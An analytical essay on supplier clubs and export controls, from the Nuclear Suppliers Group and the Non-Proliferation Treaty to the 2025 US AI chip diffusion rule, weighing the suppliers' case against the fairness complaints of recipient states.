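# Supplier clubs and tiered access: how technology holders set export rules for others, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group to AI chips

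## How export controls and supplier clubs work

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most states that make reactors, rockets, weapons or advanced electronics have one. Such a law is weak on its own because a buyer refused in one country can try another. Since the early 1970s, exporting states have therefore formed supplier clubs, which are informal groups whose members agree on common rules for selling a sensitive technology and apply them through their own laws. Five such clubs exist today. In January 2025 the United States, acting alone, wrote a similar rule for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, sorting the world's countries into three tiers of access.

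The states that write export rules already have the technology the rules cover. Supporters see the rules as a way to keep dangerous technology from spreading, while many of the states that the rules apply to see them as a privilege for the states that wrote them. In an actual sale, the rules mostly require paperwork, and judging between the two views requires knowing what that paperwork does.

### One sale, from control list to licence

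Suppose an American firm wants to sell a precision machine tool to an engine-maker abroad. The tool can cut turbine blades and parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which makes it a dual-use item, a good with both civilian and military uses.

An exporting firm starts with the control list, which names the goods, software and know-how that need an export licence. Governments try to keep such lists narrow. Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club for nuclear trade, adds a dual-use item, its members consider whether proliferators have sought it, whether it can be controlled in practice, how many suppliers there are and how much ordinary industry uses it. Even so, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the club for conventional arms and related technology, has more than 1,000 items on its dual-use list, according to its secretariat. An item missing from every list may still need a licence. Since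 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has expected its members to require one for any unlisted item that may be intended for work on a nuclear explosive, which officials call a catch-all control.

In the United States, the application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. *Part 750*, the BIS regulation on processing applications, sets the timetable. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS checks that the firm has classified the machine correctly. It then approves the sale, gives notice that it intends to refuse, or refers the application to other departments. A machine tool listed for nuclear reasons mainly concerns the Department of Energy, and an interagency group chaired by the State Department may also discuss it. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal and must give legal grounds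 for a refusal. If a department doesn't respond in time, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go to two committees in turn, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days.

Time spent on several kinds of inquiry doesn't count toward that limit. One is the check on the end user, the party that will use the machine. Officials try to establish who the engine-maker is, whether it is reliable, and whether the application describes it truthfully. If the engine-maker or its government prevents the check, officials consider that in their decision. They may also ask the buyer's government for a formal assurance about the machine's use. Members of the missile club follow a similar routine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.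 They consider whether the buyer's country wants weapons of mass destruction and whether the stated purpose is credible, and they seek a pledge that the buyer will not pass on the item, or copies of it, without permission.

License decisions depend a good deal on the presumption officials start from. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial requires the applicant to give them a reason to agree. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) places its Category I items (complete systems able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and their major subsystems) under an "unconditional strong presumption of denial", and members rarely license them. The same buyer can face different review policies for different items. A US rule of August 2020, explained on BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page, applied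 case-by-case review to applications to supply Huawei and its affiliates with certain foreign-made items for telecom equipment below the 5G standard, and a presumption of denial to the rest. A government can also change its review policy without changing the control list, as the United States did for certain semiconductors in January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

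If BIS intends to refuse a licence for the machine tool, it must tell the firm why, as far as secrecy permits, and what changes might get the application approved. The firm has 20 days to respond and, once the refusal is final, 45 days to appeal. If BIS approves the application, the licence covers only the item, use and parties named in it. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day it was issued.

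### Rules that follow the item abroad

Some years later, the engine-maker wants to sell the machine second-hand to a firm in a third country. US law still applies even though no American takes part in the deal, because BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation on the scope of US controls, covers all items of US origin "wherever located". Not every resale needs a licence, so the engine-maker has to check the list and the destination again to see whether this one does.

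The same regulation extends to goods that foreigners make with American parts. An item usually falls under US rules if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the few destinations under the heaviest US restrictions. So a German machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts would ordinarily fall under US rules if exported to Iran but not if exported to Brazil.

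For some goods BIS sets the threshold at zero. For example, certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, fall under US rules if they contain any controlled American content and are bound for the production of advanced chips. The ordinary threshold applies instead if the country that first exports the machines has put them on its own control list, as BIS notes Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

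The foreign-direct-product rules reach furthest. Under them, an item with no American parts can still be subject to US law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. The same applies if the plant that made it, or one essential machine in that plant, is such a product, and testing equipment counts. Each rule covers only a certain class of product going to certain destinations or end users, so most foreign goods fall outside the rules, but most advanced chips are covered. Their makers, wherever they are, rely on American design software and production equipment, and the rule for these chips applies to destinations worldwide. The United States kept that scope when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule also covers later changes of use.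 A data centre abroad that bought its chips for one purpose and later starts renting out a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies needs a licence for the change, even if its present operator had no part in the original purchase.

Other governments need not accept any of this under their own law, and BIS concedes that compliance with its rules relieves nobody of obligations under foreign law. But the United States can penalise governments that refuse. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists import restrictions and new licence requirements on chips among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

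### Two classes of state, and what inspectors check

Nuclear exports have a further layer of rules because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already divides buyers into two classes. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts safeguards.

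Safeguards are inspections and bookkeeping meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these accounts using measurements, seals and cameras. Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards.

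The drafters never defined that phrase about equipment. Exporters that read it strictly would lose orders to those that read it loosely, so between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier states met in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading. The Zangger Committee's *History* records three conditions for supplying non-nuclear-weapon states: the buyer must not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on it, and must not re-export to a state that refuses safeguards on the re-exported item. The committee's list of equipment became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

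Under the Zangger conditions, a state could keep buying supplies for an imported reactor that was open to inspectors while making weapons material in a home-built reactor that was closed to them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later closed this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a state's nuclear material, before the state receives anything on the trigger list. Like the Zangger conditions, this requirement applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

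### Five clubs

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test the year before, which had shown that a country could use technology supplied for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. The other three clubs also formed after governments found gaps in their existing controls. In 1984 a United Nations team established that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries restricted the chemicals, but their rules differed, and buyers soon tried to get round them. According to the Australia Group's *About us* page, Australia then proposed a meeting to harmonise the national rules, and fifteen countries came. The seven leading industrial democracies set up the missile regime two years after that meeting. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page traces that club to the end of COCOM, the Western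 committee that had restricted trade with the communist bloc during the Cold War.

| Club | Founded | Trigger | Members now | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Undefined terms in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 39 | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | 48 | The same, plus nuclear-related dual-use items |
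| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | 42 and the EU | Chemical and biological materials and equipment |
| MTCR | 1987 | Spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | 35 | Missiles, rockets, drones and their technology |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | End of COCOM | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods |

None of the five clubs rests on a treaty of its own. The Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat describes members' decisions as "politically binding", meaning that a government that ignores them suffers embarrassment but breaks no law. The MTCR has no regime-wide means of checking whether members comply, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group never votes on a particular sale. The clubs' lists and guidelines are promises that gain legal force only through national legislation, so an exporter who ships a listed item without a licence breaks the law of the exporter's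 own country. International law supports some of these controls. Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds that treaty's parties, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges all states to have export controls.

The promises also vary in strength. Under the no-undercut rule in the nuclear and missile clubs, a member that wants to make a sale another member has refused must consult that member first. In the nuclear club, this rule applies to dual-use items. Wassenaar members report certain refusals to one another, but a refusal by one does not bind the others, so the buyer may try another member. Because the clubs decide by consensus, one unwilling government can hold up a change to a control list.

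Unlike a supplier club's guidelines, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was a regulation that a single US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued under American law. No other government negotiated it or had a vote on it, including the close allies in its most favoured tier. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, saying it had never enforced the rule.

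The rule is still comparable to the clubs. Under either, a foreign buyer faces a control list, a national licensing officer and a presumption of approval or denial, and the holders of a technology decide who can get it easily and who can't. Stopping another supplier from filling a refused order normally takes a club. For advanced chips, the foreign-direct-product rules let the United States try to do this alone, because the other supplier probably uses American tools.

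### Three forms of self-exemption

A regime contains a self-exemption if any part of it frees those who wrote it from a burden it puts on others. Self-exemptions take three forms, which do not always occur together.

Export rules can leave the holdings of the states that set them unrestricted. An export rule governs what crosses a border, so a state can restrict missile sales without limiting its own arsenal. The nuclear rules go further by setting different conditions of supply for states with and without nuclear weapons, as the Zangger and full-scope conditions show. Chemical and biological weapons are treated differently. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* notes that all of that club's participants belong to the conventions banning both. Those conventions exempt no member, so the participants have also renounced the weapons they refuse to help others build.

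Trade between members may be easier, but the clubs' own accounts differ on this. Wassenaar Arrangement members have to report arms transfers, and certain dual-use transfers and refusals, only when the destination is outside the group. The MTCR says that its guidelines treat partners and outsiders alike, and that membership entitles nobody to technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies that it discriminates, because its participants, most of them large importers, give the same assurances as anyone else. That is a fair reply about trade between members, but it does not address the exemption for nuclear-weapon states, which can import a reactor without opening all their nuclear material to inspectors. National rules can also favour insiders. Under the November 2026 chip rule, sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, need a licence unless the buyer or its parent is headquartered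 in the United States and the seller files reports.

A supplier club may grant a waiver, which exempts a particular non-member from a rule that still applies to other non-members. The waiver does not make that country a member. India is a full member of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. It does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it buys from the group's members under a 2008 waiver.

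## The suppliers' case: limits should fall on those who do not yet have the technology

Supporters of supplier clubs argue that a dangerous technology becomes more dangerous as more states acquire it. They therefore see value in an export rule that slows its spread, even if the rule places no limits on the states that already have it. Governments developed this argument for nuclear trade, and American officials made a version of it for AI chips in January 2025.

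### Why one more holder matters

Each new nuclear-armed state adds a government that might use the weapon, deliberately or by mistake. Material and designs can leak from its sites, and it may later sell them to another state. Its neighbours may decide they need the weapon too.

The risk of nuclear catastrophe can grow as more states hold the technology. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one over 50 years is then 22 per cent with five holders and 39 per cent with ten. If the danger comes from quarrels between pairs of holders, it can grow faster still, because five states make ten pairs and ten states make 45.

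With AI, American officials extended this reasoning from states to anyone who can run a powerful model. The preamble to the AI diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites government assessments that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data could give a novice protocols and help when something goes wrong. Officials also worried about theft, and storing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in more places gives thieves more targets. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, BIS thought evasion even harder to stop for weights than for chips because a copy can be sent anywhere in the world instantly.

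### Why sellers want a common rule

Suppose two countries can build the same uranium enrichment plant. If one refuses a doubtful buyer and the other accepts, the buyer still gets the plant and the first country loses the order. Both governments can foresee this, so both have a reason to sell, even if each would prefer that nobody did. One stated purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines is to keep "the normal process of commercial competition" from helping to spread nuclear weapons. The group's no-undercut rule serves the same purpose.

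A gap in the control list can do as much harm as a lax seller. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that relied heavily on dual-use items outside the group's guidelines, which it used to build equipment that the guidelines covered. The group responded in 1992 with a second set of guidelines for dual-use items.

BIS faced a similar problem with chips, which Chinese companies were buying through subsidiaries in countries where the US controls did not apply. The diffusion rule therefore required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for buyers that BIS considered low-risk.

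Supporters argue that a club suits this task better than a universal treaty because only the sellers have to agree. A treaty open to everyone would let the intended targets of a restriction help write it. The early Nuclear Suppliers Group could also include major suppliers that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For chips, the necessary group might be smaller still. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the nuclear group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

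Export limits take nothing away from the states that already hold the technology. Supporters reply that abolishing the Nuclear Suppliers Group would make it easier for other states to build nuclear warheads without removing any from the American or Russian arsenal. They think no gain in fairness could justify that.

Suppliers add that restricted states benefit too, because the same rule restricts their neighbours. A government that doesn't want a bomb may care more about whether its neighbour can build one than about its own paperwork. Common conditions may also help trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group argues that they help exporting governments justify sales, and that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

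That last claim comes from the sellers, and a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. Recipients also benefit only if the controls stop the neighbour. Even then, the controls do not protect them from the states that already have the weapon.

### The official case for the AI diffusion rule

In its January 2025 fact sheet, the White House made arguments about both security and American leadership. It warned that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could aid the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wanted to avoid moving a critical technology offshore and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the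 infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while helping American AI to spread globally.

The White House said it left 18 allies and partners unrestricted because they protected technology well and their technology sectors fitted American security and foreign policy interests. Most other countries faced limits, but BIS promised large clusters of chips to those willing to accept security conditions.

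Officials had already tried this kind of bargain with one company. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes months of negotiation with G42, an Emirati technology company. To get Nvidia chips, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. Officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such case-by-case deals. They also believed China could not yet export AI chips in large numbers, which left buyers with few alternatives and gave Washington leverage.

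The security argument is a good reason to require locks, audits and background checks at foreign data centres, but a weaker reason for some of the rule's other limits. Gibson Dunn reports that, by BIS's own explanation, the allowances for approved companies from the middle group would have left them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models. The limit would have held these companies back even though they had already met BIS's security requirements.

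The US government treats American leadership as itself a matter of security. The rule's preamble quotes the 2018 export control law, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Some supporters outside government give priority to the lead itself. Anthropic, the AI developer, argued in a submission that the rule would let America "solidify and grow its global lead" and set the technology's standards. The think tank IAPS, in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, called control of computing power the most promising way to steer "AI power" towards America and its partners. But a country can fear the misuse of AI without agreeing that American leadership is the remedy.

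The rule's treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fits the security argument badly. It controlled only weights that developers kept private. An American company could have published a model for the whole world, including China, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to one Chinese customer. There were practical reasons for this, since nobody can recall a published file, but the rule also left American developers free to publish in the first place.

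### Proposals for an AI chip club

The diffusion rule was the work of one government. Several authors have proposed international versions, and they ask much more of the members.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The agreement's members would agree not to export large quantities of the newest chips to states that failed the check. The members would probably be the United States and its allies. Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing chip controls and American fears of espionage.

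An outsider would not get the newest chips until it met the agency's standards. Stockpiling would not help for long, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. Members would have to regulate their own AI developers, follow the agency's safeguards, keep track of their chips and avoid "excessively risky" training runs. Tracking could begin with a registry based on reports from only six companies, followed by random audits and later by chips that stop working if diverted.

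Belfield argues that governments would want to join so that they could keep buying chips and so that no "compute haven" could undercut their regulations, much as tax havens undercut taxes. The scheme depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found ways to manage with far less.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise makes chips a benefit of membership. Any state that joined could buy chips under a presumption of approval, in return for accepting monitoring of its chips and chip production. Other states could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. The presumption would not cover those machines even for members, because a state could join, build its own factories and then withdraw. New members would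 therefore still depend on the current producers.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most direct restrictions on the holders. Its "Compute Pause Button" would be a worldwide system for stopping any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Buyers would face export licences and identity checks, as they do under a supplier club, while producers would face production quotas, hardware limits on computation and audits of their supply chains. In principle the system would cover every country, and the present leaders would have the most to give up. The paper doesn't assume that the political will for this exists.

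*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making chip exports conditional on tamper-resistant verification built into the chips. Foreign buyers would have to accept hardware that others can audit, and the chipmaking countries would have to get their manufacturers to build it. To explain why leading AI countries would agree, the paper argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and that governments with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. These are good reasons to put verification into chips for export, but they don't explain why a leading AI country would let foreigners check the chips it uses at home.

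### Why not limit the holders too?

The argument from risk applies to present holders as much as to new ones. In the calculation above, the risk is 22 per cent with five holders and 39 per cent with ten, so going from ten back to five would lower it as much as going from five to ten raises it. Anyone who would refuse a sixth state because of these figures has the same reason to ask the first five to disarm, or at least to accept limits.

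Defenders usually reply that an export rule is the wrong instrument for limiting those who already hold the technology. They say such limits belong in treaties, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does contain a promise to negotiate disarmament. This is a fair defence of the rule, since export controls are not meant to reduce arsenals, but it does little to defend governments that enforce the rule energetically and neglect the treaty's promise. The argument is also weaker for AI, because the diffusion rule had no companion treaty.

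For AI, officials could point out that the rule restricted American companies as well. Those with blanket permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group. These limits were a real burden, but they restricted only where the companies put their chips, and the companies could still train whatever they liked at home.

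Another common reply is that the restrictions are conditional, so outsiders can gain access by behaving responsibly. The strength of this reply depends on the conditions. Under the diffusion rule, a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's chip allowance, which was still much less than the unlimited access of the 18. In a public comment of May 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, asked BIS to define what countries must do to get more computing power. Its suggested criteria included cybersecurity and export controls, which bear directly on theft and smuggling, but also commitment to US foreign policy interests, which a state could fail to show even if it guarded its chips perfectly.

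Some defenders see limits on newcomers as a step towards limits on everyone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a later agreement would need. This is probably the best of the replies, because it gives the inequality a purpose and an endpoint. But success could remove the motive for the later agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong export controls and security preserved the American lead, the United States could, at least for a while, govern advanced AI through its own law and might not need an international agreement. The holders also cannot wait indefinitely if Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, is right that export controls may buy time without containing a technology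 permanently.

Belfield concedes that critics may call the chip agreement unfair for the same reasons as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He answers by comparing it with the present controls, which already cut China off from advanced chips. The agreement would let China regain access if it gave assurances that others could verify, which makes it better than an embargo. Its fairness would depend on whether the members kept their own commitments, and that part of the plan has become harder to carry out since 2024. It relied partly on an American executive order requiring developers to report large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

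A club of this kind would also need a way to act against its most powerful member. The obvious penalty is to withhold chips, but the United States designs most of the best ones, though it doesn't make them alone. Discussing a separate plan for a joint AI project, Belfield points out that the Netherlands and the East Asian producers could slow a purely American effort by withholding what they supply. The same leverage could in principle hold the United States to a chip agreement, if allies that rely on American protection were willing to use it.

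## The recipients' case: one rule for holders and another for everyone else

Governments that buy under export rules written by others have four main complaints. They had no vote on the rules. They gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises that the holders have since neglected or hedged with new conditions. Being refused ordinary industrial goods slows their development. And some buyers get better terms because they are friends of the sellers, regardless of how they have used the technology. Critics usually make these complaints together, but a good answer to one may not answer the others.

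### Rules written without the buyers

Seven governments drew up the first guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at private meetings in London. The group now has 48 members, so about 145 of the 193 states in the United Nations have no say in its decisions. In 2004 the 15 members of the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls.

Suppliers answer that a club's guidelines bind only its members. A member promises to sell on certain conditions, and a buyer that dislikes them can decline. This is legally correct, but most other large suppliers will set the same conditions. The answer also doesn't fit the American chip rules, which apply directly to foreign companies. A Brazilian firm that wants to resell an American chip to Chile must first check whether US law allows it, and neither Brazil nor Chile helped write that law.

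Giving every buyer a vote would let the target of a rule block it, as suppliers fear. But a club could publish its draft rules and take comments from the states they would affect, or explain a refusal to the buyer's government. The objection to universal membership doesn't apply to these measures, because neither gives buyers a veto.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Consent is less of a problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because states chose to join it. Eight non-aligned countries sat on the committee that negotiated it in the 1960s, and one of them, India, disliked the result and stayed out. The states that joined without nuclear weapons renounced such weapons in return for two promises.

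Article IV affirms the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long argued at the treaty's review conferences that suppliers restrict peaceful trade in ways Article IV does not allow. Whether the clubs added to the treaty's bargain depends on which condition they set. Requiring full-scope safeguards imposed no new obligation on the treaty's non-nuclear parties, which had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear material under Article III. The requirement hurt India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined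 the treaty. The treaty's parties endorsed it in 1995.

Other conditions go beyond the treaty. Under guidelines that the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised in 2011, members normally sell plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel only to countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The treaty does not require this protocol, so a country can comply fully with the treaty and still not qualify to buy these plants.

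Suppliers reply that Article IV was always conditional. The right applies only "in conformity with" Articles I and II, which forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, so a government secretly working on a bomb cannot claim it. This reading is sound, but it leaves open who decides that a buyer has broken its duties. Inspectors report their findings to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, where the accused state can answer them. But an exporting government can refuse a licence based on its own intelligence, without showing the buyer any evidence.

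The reply also doesn't cover the case that worries suppliers most, in which a country lawfully builds an enrichment plant and later leaves the treaty. Suppliers have good reason to worry about this, but it is a reason to change the bargain, and buyers can fairly ask what they would get in return.

Article VI is harder for the holders to answer. They can say that it obliges them to negotiate but sets no deadline for reaching agreement. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously read it as a duty to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The opinion was advisory and also set no deadline, but it rules out the interpretation most convenient for the holders, that occasional talks are enough.

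The non-nuclear states once had some leverage over this. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and at the 1995 conference they could have insisted on another fixed term and made the next renewal depend on progress. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely. Thomas Graham led the American effort to secure the extension. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute it partly to a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. This plausible explanation supports the suppliers' claim that restricted states benefit from restriction. But the extension also left the non-nuclear states, which had kept their side of the bargain, with no way to make the five nuclear-weapon states meet their obligations.

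### "Nuclear apartheid"

India could not appeal to Articles IV and VI because it had refused to sign the treaty. It objected to the division of states into two classes itself. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998), Indian officials had been calling the system a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s. The best-known statement of this objection came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, a few months after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998.

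*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) objects both to the privilege of the five recognised nuclear powers and to the protection their allies enjoy. It describes a security system stretching "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", in which most countries either have nuclear weapons or are protected by an ally's. The United States protected the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia. Only Africa and southern Asia were left outside, and India, in Singh's account, also had two nuclear-armed neighbours working together. Singh called these different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". On this view, Canada or Japan, though formally a have-not, gives up little by renouncing a bomb because it can rely on an ally's.

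Singh asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they make the five recognized nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence should fail in South Asia if it works in the West. He concluded that the world should choose between universal disarmament and "equal security" for everyone.

A supplier can answer both questions without claiming that Indians are less responsible than Americans. A nuclear weapon may protect the state that owns it while raising the risk for everyone else, so each government can have a reason to want one even if the world would be safer with fewer. Pakistan, for example, held its tests about two weeks after India's. But this is also an argument for the five to disarm.

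So the argument from equality is sound as far as it goes, but it could justify either disarming every country or allowing every country nuclear weapons. Singh preferred disarmament in principle, but India had just armed itself, and one part of his essay is headed "Join the club". It presents India's new status as a fact that others could neither grant nor deny. India's joining would have added one member to the club without changing the position of the remaining have-nots.

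Indian and other critics doubted that unfairness had much to do with the tests. A writer in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that India was more secure than it had been ten years earlier, and that the tests betrayed its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* points to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, along with a public thirst for recognition. Bad motives wouldn't make the argument about unfairness wrong, and resentment has effects whether or not it is justified. The Nautilus Institute's article reports that leaders in India and Pakistan had come to see the nuclear test ban treaty as in their national interest, but that domestic politics kept them from signing it.

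Suppliers also point out that several critics later wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa became members in the 1990s, and India has sought membership since receiving its waiver. Suppliers argue that if the rules were as unjust as apartheid, these governments would hardly have asked to help run them.

The first three cases do support the suppliers' case, because they show that a state could get in by opening its nuclear facilities to inspection and renouncing the bomb. India's bid shows less. A government can think a rule unfair and still prefer to be among the states it favors, particularly if it has no hope of abolishing the rule. When a critic joins, the states still outside lose an ally, but their complaint is no more or less valid.

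### Development, and the votes at the United Nations

Recipient countries complain that controls on dual-use goods such as machine tools hold back their development. A country building up its industry needs these goods in large numbers, and if a licence is refused or long delayed, it may lose a factory that had nothing to do with weapons.

China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) reports that it was China's first arms-control proposal there in 30 years. The resulting resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021), notes "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist. It calls for control arrangements to be "transparent and open to participation by all States".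 The Non-Aligned Movement had used nearly the same language for years.

Much of the rest adapts Article IV. In the treaty, the "inalienable right" is a right to develop nuclear energy, and only the treaty's parties have it. The resolution recognises an inalienable right "of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes of any kind. This is closer to a right to buy than a right to build, and it extends beyond nuclear goods and to countries that never accepted the treaty's duties. Pakistan, one of those countries, was a co-sponsor.

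The operative part is much milder. It urges governments not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and leaves their non-proliferation duties intact. A supplier can endorse that request without changing anything. The text also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on which restrictions are undue, but it doesn't identify any.

The vote on the resolution doesn't show a united developing world. The text got 75 votes in committee, which the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1* describes as a narrow approval. The UN General Assembly then adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions and another 30 states not voting. Since the Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, at least 40 of them did not vote for a text written largely in the movement's own words. Some may have been absent, and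 others may not have wanted to take China's side against Western suppliers.

The sponsors were an odd group to speak for the excluded, because some of them help run the system they were asking other exporters to relax. Of the 27 countries that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists, four (Belarus, China, Kazakhstan and Russia) belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any member can hold up a new rule. China and Russia are also nuclear-weapon states.

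The UN General Assembly adopted a successor in December 2022 and a fourth resolution in the series in December 2026. By then China was connecting the issue to AI. A foreign ministry spokesman said that AI was widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain", the state news agency Xinhua reported (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, 2026). He also said that the resolution had passed by a large majority. A separate UN vote in November 2026 was closer. Over objections from the United States and the European Union, a committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

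The development argument against export controls is probably stronger for chips than for most nuclear goods. Few buyers want centrifuge components for anything except enriching uranium, whereas the chips that could train a dangerous model also run hospital software and translation services. Limits on chips will therefore block a larger share of harmless uses. Nobody knows how much development the older controls have prevented, because it is hard to count factories that were never built.

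Suppliers also reply, more bluntly, that no state is owed a sale. A government may refuse to let its companies export something for any reason or none, and Article IV's promise to facilitate exchange does not entitle a particular buyer to a particular machine. This argument works well for one seller acting alone, but less well under a no-undercut rule, because the buyer then faces a joint decision. It hardly works at all for the foreign-direct-product rules. If a Taiwanese manufacturer is willing to sell a chip and an Indian firm is willing to buy it, the American right not to sell doesn't explain why the United States may stop them. Stopping them needs a separate justification, such as a serious danger from that particular buyer.

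### Friends, and the governments in the lower tier

Singh complained of favouritism as well as inequality. He accused the declared nuclear powers of passing weapons technology to "preferred clients" without being penalised. His main example is China's help to Pakistan. In 1987 Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist confirmed in an interview that the country had the bomb, but the United States, which needed Pakistan for its operations in Afghanistan, went on denying it. Singh was not a neutral witness, but his complaint is about the nuclear powers' own conduct, so the usual defence that access depends on good behaviour does not answer it. India later benefited from the same kind of treatment when it received its waiver.

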